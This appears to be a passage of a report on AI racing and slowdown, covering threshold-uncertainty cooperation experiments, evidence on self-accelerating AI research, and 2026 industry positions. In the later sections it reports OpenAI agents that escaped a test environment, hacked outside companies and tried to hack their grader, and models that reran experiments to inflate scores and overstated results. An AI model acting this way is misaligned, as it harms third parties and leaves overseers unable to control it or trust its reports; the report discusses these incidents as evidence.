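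The ten players would therefore do best as a group if they all contributed everything. Each would then end up with €10, compared with a loss of €4 if nobody contributed (leaving aside the separate €20). But if the other nine contribute everything, the tenth can expect €18 by contributing only the cheap chips, so uncertainty about the threshold has turned the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

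Uncertainty about the threshold, which is a kind of fundamental uncertainty, therefore creates strategic uncertainty. All the players knew the same odds and payoffs, but when the threshold was unknown they had much less reason to trust each other and their behaviour was harder to predict. With a loss of €15, group totals ranged from 136 to 159 chips when the threshold was known and from 55 to 107 when it was not. The players' guesses about the threshold were accurate on average, so they did not misjudge the odds.

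Uncertainty about the threshold was also the main obstacle to cooperation. Telling players where the threshold lay would have made contributing worthwhile for anyone who expected the others to do their share. Guaranteeing that the others would contribute would not have been enough, because a self-interested player would still have done better by holding back.

Impact uncertainty did no such harm because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was nearly twice what a player could save by contributing nothing. The result might not hold if the loss could be trivial, or if players disagreed about its likely size. The possible losses in the experiment ranged only from €10 to €20. Estimates of the harm from AI vary far more, and a developer who expects little harm might not think it worth avoiding.

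### How narrow the uncertainty must be

Scientists can sometimes narrow down a threshold without locating it exactly. In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how narrow the range must be for cooperation to survive. If the range is w chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, which is worth 15/w euros to the player who pays for it. An expensive chip is therefore worth buying if

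15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1,

or if w is no more than about 15.8. Cooperation should survive a range of 145 to 155 and collapse at 140 to 160. They tested this by adding three narrower ranges to two of their earlier versions, with 100 students in each:

| Threshold | Mean total pledged | Mean total contributed | Players who gave at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 147 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 151 | 154 | 80% |
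| 140 to 160 | 151 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 154 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 158 | 77 | 18% |

When the threshold for catastrophe lay somewhere between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups eliminated the risk, and the other six had between a 30% and an 80% chance of escaping catastrophe. When the range was 140 to 160, every group was certain to suffer catastrophe. The average pledge was the same in both versions, so no one could have told from the pledges alone which groups would fail.

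In the formula, the widest range of possible thresholds at which cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the loss. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, even a range of 100 to 200 would leave the players in a coordination game. Doubt about the size of the loss did little harm to cooperation, but the size itself determines how much threshold uncertainty a group can tolerate. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe to mean extinction might hold back with only a very vague idea of where the danger starts, while someone who expects a costly but survivable disaster would need a much more precise idea. No laboratory can test a loss on that scale, and Barrett and Dannenberg tested the dividing line at only one size of loss.

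### Unknown odds

The players in these games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Nobody can give an AI developer such odds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) compared known odds with unknown ones in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*. They gave 180 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account ended up below the threshold, every player in the group lost 90% of the money they had kept.

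Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another ten knew only that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. For the last ten, it was drawn from a bag of numbered balls that another student had filled in any way they liked, without knowing the purpose, so neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds. The groups that knew the threshold contributed an average of €121, and all ten reached €120. Those that knew only the odds contributed an average of €101, and two reached €120. Those that knew neither contributed an average of €83, and none reached €120.

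The drop from €121 to €101 is weaker evidence of a failure to cooperate than it looks. When the threshold could be as high as €240, the players could be certain of safety only by contributing everything they had. A group's expected payoff was highest if it contributed €100 and accepted a 54% chance of catastrophe. The groups that knew the odds contributed almost exactly that much on average, although purely selfish players would have contributed no more than €40 between them. The further drop to €83 looks more like a breakdown in cooperation, but it was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for the groups' proposals and first-round payments.

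First-round contributions predicted later contributions much better than players' proposals did. Among groups that did not know the odds, the correlation with later contributions was 0.78 for first-round contributions and 0.24 for proposals. The group that gave least overall gave €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the group that gave most gave €14 in the first round and €118 in total. Players' explanations suggest that early contributions influenced others, though generous groups may also simply have been generous throughout. When the odds were unknown, 40% of players said they had given less than they planned because others gave little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known.

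### Warnings during the game

Developers are more likely to learn about a threshold while they are already approaching it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning can rescue cooperation at that stage. They had 240 people in Australia play the ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. Some groups started with a threshold between $0 and $240 and unexpectedly received a narrower range after five rounds. There were ten groups in each version:

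| What the players knew about the threshold | Mean total contributed | Mean chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Groups that received the vaguer warning contributed slightly more but were no safer, because the warning also ruled out the chance that a small contribution would be enough. The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the remaining rounds. The rise in the chance of safety from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant, but with so few groups the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups reached $132, which would have guaranteed safety. An equal share of that was $22 per player, $2 more than an equal share of the $120 most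 groups were aiming for.

Threshold uncertainty did less damage in this experiment than in Barrett and Dannenberg's original game, where the chance of avoiding catastrophe was close to zero. Repeated rounds may have helped, because players could see whether others were contributing and respond. But the games also differed in how contributions affected the risk. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the first 100 chips did not reduce it, whereas in this one every dollar did.

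People can also learn from a warning that danger is closer than they thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* with 750 people recruited online, who played in groups of five with 40 tokens each. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was higher. Of those given a new range of 135 to 165, 28% reached 150 tokens, as did 36% of those given a range of 145 to 155. Among groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, 28% reached 150 tokens, compared with 64% of those that knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150.

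The warned groups responded by giving much more in the second half of the game, and nearly all of them passed 100 tokens, the midpoint of the range they had started with. But a group could pay in at most 100 tokens over the last five rounds, so any group that had paid in fewer than 50 before those rounds could no longer reach 150.

In the same experiment, uncertainty did not reduce contributions when the threshold was low. Groups facing a range of 50 to 150 gave about as much as groups that knew the threshold was 100. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because the range was narrower than in earlier repeated games. Knowing the threshold did not always ensure success either. Every group with a known threshold of 100 reached it, but more than a third of those with a known threshold of 150 did not.

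The cost of safety probably explains those failures. If nobody contributes and catastrophe strikes, each player keeps 4 tokens. If players share the cost equally, each keeps 20 tokens when the threshold is 100 but only 10 when it is 150, so at the higher threshold they have to risk more for a smaller gain. By the same logic, developers that knew exactly where the danger lay might still fail to hold back if doing so meant giving up most of their business.

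### A race with a known risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which players raced for a prize and knew the risk exactly. In climate games, by contrast, nobody can win by outpacing the others. About 340 people recruited online completed the experiment, playing in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

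The player who had advanced further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by the game version's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players saw their current risk on screen throughout.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

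The prize rules help explain why knowing the risk made so little difference. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, its expected length, and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once, while the other keeps choosing Safe, wins outright with only a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points. Each player is tempted to edge ahead because a small lead is worth many points and adds little risk.

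The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. In a model that included both players' previous moves and their positions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

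Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as proof of cause and effect. A setback hurt only the winner, and the players could not talk to each other. The experiment suggests that people will race despite a known risk to themselves, but it did not test whether they would race towards a known disaster that would hit both players.

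### Do the results apply to AI?

The participants were students and online volunteers playing for small sums. Governments and companies have more to lose and more time to negotiate, and they can agree on penalties or other measures that change the incentives. The effect of the incentives seems most likely to carry over, because Barrett and Dannenberg predicted where cooperation should break down and then found that it did. The players' generosity is less likely to carry over. Many contributed their cheap chips when self-interest favoured giving nothing, and a company answerable to its shareholders might not.

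Frontier AI also has fewer decision-makers than a ten-player climate game. Barrett and Dannenberg expected larger groups to find it harder to coordinate and to resist free-riding, so a handful of leading developers might do better than the students in their experiment.

Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 as evidence from outside the laboratory. Countries agreed to keep global warming below 2 °C, a limit they presented as scientific, and then pledged emission cuts too small to meet it. This fits the pattern in the experiments, but countries also had ordinary reasons to leave the cuts to others, and a single case cannot show how much the uncertain threshold mattered.

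The climate games are too optimistic a guide to AI because they offer no prize for getting ahead. A player who held back chips saved only their price, whereas a developer that keeps going while its rivals slow may also gain customers or a strategic lead. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, if holding back an expensive chip were worth €2 instead of €1, the widest range of uncertainty under which cooperation could hold would shrink from 15.8 chips to 7.7. None of these experiments combines a prize for getting ahead with a catastrophe that everyone shares.

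Contributions to a pool also add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. If the danger from AI depends on the most capable system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, other developers cannot make up for a leading developer that refuses to slow. Each developer would then depend on the restraint of every rival able to cross the danger threshold, even if they all knew where it was.

The players in each climate game also had the same information about the threshold, and they knew whether it was measured in chips, euros or tokens. AI developers disagree about whether a threshold exists, and they have no agreed way to measure how close they are to it. The warning that worked best in Hurlstone and colleagues' 2025 experiment gave the players a narrow range to aim for. Proof that AI progress is self-accelerating would also be a warning, but it would show developers only that they were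 approaching any threshold faster than they had thought, not where it was.

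## How much is known about whether AI progress is self-accelerating?

At the end of 2026, there was good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research at one leading developer. There was much less evidence that the speed-up was self-reinforcing, and very little about whether people would lose the ability to oversee the result. AI could speed up research without the process becoming self-reinforcing, and even a self-reinforcing process could stay under human control, though people often treat the three claims as one in public debate.

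### The evidence each claim needs

An experiment can test whether AI speeds up AI research by having researchers work on the same problem with different AI models, or with none, and comparing how long they take to reach the same result.

Whether the speed-up feeds on itself is a question about change over time. If AI makes research twice as fast and never becomes more useful than that, progress doubles its pace once and then holds steady. In a loop, better models speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next generation of models would take 12 months to develop without AI:

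| Generation | Speed-up from AI | Months needed if the work stays the same | Months needed if the work grows by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 2 times | 6 | 9 |
| Third | 3 times | 4 | 9 |

Even if AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, progress accelerates only if the work needed for each step in capability stays the same. Evidence that progress is self-accelerating would therefore have to show that equal steps are taking less and less time, and that AI is the reason rather than extra chips or staff.

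Whether AI progresses too fast for human oversight depends partly on how quickly people improve their methods for checking and controlling AI, and AI might speed up that work too. Better evidence than speed alone would be whether evaluators can still measure what models can do, and whether developers catch misbehaviour before it does harm.

### Code and workload

According to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These are the company's own counts. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported an eightfold increase and warned that this figure overstated the gain in productivity.

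If research had sped up as much as code output, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times faster between the second and third quarters (the two baselines differ slightly). Outside evaluators who worked at the company that summer and autumn found no speedup close to that size. People ask for more code when it becomes easier to produce, and coding is only part of research.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, calculates that eight times as much code still implies that researchers became more than twice as productive. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the analysis. The estimated gain depends on how research output is assumed to grow with the amount of code. If it grows with the square root, eight times the code yields 2.8 times the research. If it grows with the cube root, the research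 only doubles. A rise in code output supports the claim that AI speeds up research, but it doesn't show whether the next model will speed it up further or whether anyone is checking the work properly.

Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate covers more than coding, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so a change in how lenient the ratings were could be mistaken for a change in the work. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If people did the other 74% no faster than before, and Claude's share took them no time, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The steep rise might be the start of self-accelerating progress, but it could also occur if Claude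 had just become good enough for a limited set of jobs.

Asking staff how much AI helps them has its own problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. People can also finish a task faster without producing more value, and METR (2026) tried to distinguish the two in its own survey.

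METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured performance rather than relying on opinions. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Opus 4.6 had come out only that February, so AI's usefulness for this kind of work was still rising quickly. But the pilot covered only one task, and it had an easily measured goal, which much research lacks.

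### An outside look at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

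METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on an Anthropic index of benchmark results, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

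METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the explanation. Taken literally, these estimates mean that progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and was twice as fast with it.

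That is good evidence that AI speeds up research, at least at Anthropic and on tasks with clear answers, but weaker evidence that progress is self-accelerating. Comparing the rates before and after October 2025 can show that progress got faster, but not that it is still getting faster. A single jump to twice the old speed would fit the estimate equally well.

Amodei said in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. That would be a second acceleration, several months after the first, as a self-accelerating loop should produce. But this is an executive's judgement without a figure to support it, and METR's data covered only the first few months after the change he describes.

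### Trends outside the companies

Independent tests also suggest that progress has sped up. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models were getting better at the skills AI research needs, but those skills were getting harder to measure.

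Self-acceleration is hard to detect partly because the tests are becoming too easy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on METR's judgement calls. Evaluators may therefore be unable to track the trend when a change in it would matter most.

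Total growth can also accelerate without any company growing faster, because the fastest-growing company makes up more of the total over time. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic's share increased, total growth sped up even if neither company's did. An index of the best available models could accelerate in the same way if a faster-improving developer took the lead.

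### What AI cannot yet do alone

AI agents are already good at research tasks that a computer can score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as training small language models efficiently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had done the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt. Sol found training settings, chose the chips and ran the script, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

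Inventing a useful method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. They had to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had recently published, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither had seen the paper. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's brought no improvement.

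The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still did not match it. Fable 5 also failed to match it when Epoch AI gave it the text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Owen and Bye still describe recent progress as exceptionally fast, and think models would have done far worse a year earlier.

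*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling a chatbot's personality and the other about detecting failures in a type of neural network. For each question, they had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

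The agents had done all the engineering without help. They failed because they tested promising ideas on small, poorly chosen datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and answered criticism by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all of the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with it.

Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report, reported that some experts thought a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, would fix part of the problem. But stronger models had similar weaknesses in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of six models met the organization's standard for its employees. In research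 tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

These results are strong evidence that AI cannot yet do AI research without people, but much weaker evidence against self-accelerating progress, because AI can make researchers faster without replacing them. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. A team that hands its engineering to AI but still chooses the research questions could speed up considerably, and each better model could take over a little more of the work.

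### Does computing power limit the loop?

Researchers test ideas by training and running models, and an AI system that produces ten times as many ideas does not produce more chips to test them on. Suppose waiting for experiments takes 30% of a project's time and AI cannot shorten the wait. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would be only about 3.3 times as fast. The Decoder describes Anthropic's scenario for full self-improvement, in which computing power is the only remaining limit on the pace.

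The limit could move, however. The script in METR's pilot trained a model, and faster training scripts allow more experiments on the same chips. Todd also points out that higher revenue pays for more computing power. That would also be a loop, but it depends on sales as well as research.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. A lack of computing power doesn't seem to have held back the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment either, since they left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. A more telling test would hold computing power fixed and measure how much faster research goes as the models improve. If the gains shrank with each new model, the feedback loop would be weak even though AI was helping a great deal.

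### Signs about oversight

Amodei's case that AI could advance faster than developers' ability to control it also rests on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. The incident shows that developers already fail at times to control their agents, but not whether safety methods will improve more slowly than the models do.

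A smaller problem in Epoch AI's test was that both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would improve their scores, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Researchers who use such models have to check everything, which slows research. If they stop checking to go faster, they lose some oversight.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk still looked low for the models the company had in mid-July. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

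### What the companies themselves do not know

Some of the uncertainty exists only outside the companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible.

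Even with access to Anthropic's data, METR could not determine how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic was uncertain too. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic may still know more than METR learned, because METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

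Each company also sees mainly its own research. FutureSearch notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. This could mean that Google is behind Anthropic, or that the two companies set their thresholds differently.

### Can measurement settle the question in time?

Measurement could soon settle how much AI speeds up research. METR could repeat its pilot with more people, more tasks and each new model, and publish results within months. Epoch AI has proposed tracking more than sixty tasks in AI research and scoring each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. The scores could show which parts of research still depend on people.

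A self-accelerating loop would take longer to confirm. With about a year of data, METR could only estimate that progress on Anthropic's index was probably between 1.5 and 2.8 times as fast as before. It would take more data to tell whether the pace had doubled and then held steady or was still rising, and AI would keep improving while evaluators collected that data. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, then during METR's eleven weeks there it made as much progress as it would once have made in about five months. METR's judgement that the mid-July models might have crossed the early warning threshold came out in November.

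In September 2026, Amodei thought a dangerous swarm might be 6 to 12 months away. On that timetable, developers would have to decide whether to slow down by some point between March and September 2027. By then they could have a good estimate of how much AI speeds up research and some evidence about whether progress is self-accelerating, but they would still not know whether future safety methods could keep up.

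How much this matters depends on what a developer already believes. In the worked example at the start, slowing could make sense only if the probability of dangerous acceleration, q, was at least 0.20. A developer that sees a 15% chance of danger if progress is self-accelerating has a q of at most 0.15, even with proof of a loop. If it instead puts that chance at 60% and the chance of a loop at 50%, its q is 0.3, and it does not need to wait for better measurements before looking for rivals willing to slow with it.

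## Which doubt holds back AI companies and governments today?

In 2026, many leaders of AI companies said they wanted a slower pace but that their rivals made it impossible. President Trump mostly said the danger was exaggerated. People's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, especially when so much money is involved. But each explanation for the lack of a slowdown also predicts how a company or government will behave, and the events of 2026 tested some of those predictions.

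### What each explanation predicts

If a company keeps racing only because it doubts that its rivals would slow down, it would likely slow when they do and support rules that bind everyone. A company that doubts the danger would likely dispute the evidence and see little point in such rules. A third possibility is that a company accepts the danger but has so much to gain from winning that it would race even if it were sure everyone else would stop. Its incentives would then be the obstacle to slowing down.

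| What prevents a slowdown | View of the danger | Rules that bind everyone | If rivals visibly slow | With a clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about rivals | Serious | Supports them | Slows too | Can slow while the lead lasts |
| Doubt about the danger | Unproven or exaggerated | Opposes them | Races | Races |
| Incentives to race | May accept it | May support them | Races | Races |

A developer's support for binding rules doesn't show whether it is held back by doubt about rivals or by its own incentives. In the worked example, a developer that puts the probability of danger at 0.1 is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it would vote for a law that slowed everyone but break a voluntary agreement. A developer that puts the probability at 0.6 would vote for the same law and keep the agreement. Lobbying for a law suggests a company takes the danger fairly seriously, but it doesn't show what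 the company would do if its rivals stopped.

How a company uses a lead would be better evidence of which doubt holds it back. A company six months ahead of its rivals can delay by up to six months without falling behind, so fear of being overtaken cannot fully explain why it doesn't slow down at all.

### From Davos to the summer

At the annual meeting in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei expected AI to surpass people at everything within perhaps one or two years, and wished Hassabis's estimate of five to ten were right. The moderator pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement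 with them would be very hard to enforce. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

On another panel, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. We would expect these answers from people whose main obstacle is their rivals. Both men were also unsure about the danger, but neither offered this as a reason to keep going. Hassabis did not know whether AI could improve itself without a human in the loop, and Amodei saw a lot of uncertainty about how fast the self-improvement loop would close.

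A month later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its rivals did not. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations alone. It cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

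In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also blamed unclear evidence. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but wrote that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action by others.

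In this account, doubt about the danger did harm mostly indirectly. Anthropic was willing to take precautions without proof, but it could not use ambiguous results to convince anyone else. Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards it had planned, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, may be impossible for any company to build without government help. That reason has little to do with either doubt.

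Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations that depend on competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. A company that doubted only its rivals would make promises like these. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

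The first promise may soon be tested. Anthropic's working definition of a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In August, Anthropic privately estimated that AI was speeding up its research by just under two times, which is close to that level. It would still need clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up, which leaves it wide latitude to continue.

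In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development collectively. It said it would slow or pause its own development only if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. In a post quoted in *What's Happening Now*, Anthropic argued that one developer could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

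Willison (2026) quotes a sharper objection from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who does not favour slowing down. Howard argued that a company with the best model could hold back the frontier by refusing to use that model for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. In his view, Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard's proposal would hold back the frontier only briefly, because rivals with access to the best model would use it to build a better one. But it shows that a leader has options between racing at full speed and stopping, and Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally does not rule them out.

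### A pause without conditions

One leading developer paused training without waiting for its rivals. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the incident that Amodei later cited, in which its agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He later said the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare for some of the new capabilities.

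Concrete evidence of danger was therefore enough, at least briefly, to outweigh competitive pressure. But the breach was an unusually easy case. OpenAI's own agents had caused the harm, so pausing its own training could remove much of the risk of a repeat, and OpenAI would have borne much of the blame for another attack. In the terms of the worked example, OpenAI could remove a large share of the risk alone and gave up little by stopping briefly. In a lasting slowdown, a company gives up far more and does little about the systems that other companies are building.

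*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, appeared a week after the disclosure. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody could predict exactly how much automation would speed up progress. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

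Fortune (2026) pointed out that the signers did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that many of those he had talked to did not want a pause. Others were more alarmed, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow the race to survive, and that nobody was willing to stop alone.

People who disagree about the danger can still have good reasons to sign the same statement. In the worked example, someone who puts the probability of danger at 0.15 would not slow today even with a trustworthy rival. But if they think new evidence might raise their estimate to 0.6, their decision would then depend on the rival, so they will want ways of establishing trust to be ready by then. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies see rivals as an obstacle, but much weaker evidence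 that rivals are the only obstacle.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. If each company privately worried about the race but assumed the others did not, a public list of senior signatures could correct that mistake. But the signers spoke for themselves, so Schulman's signature does not bind Thinking Machines.

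### The September plan and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023 it made little sense to him because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed giving companies enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they had, without halting training.

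Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the replies came within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". He had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

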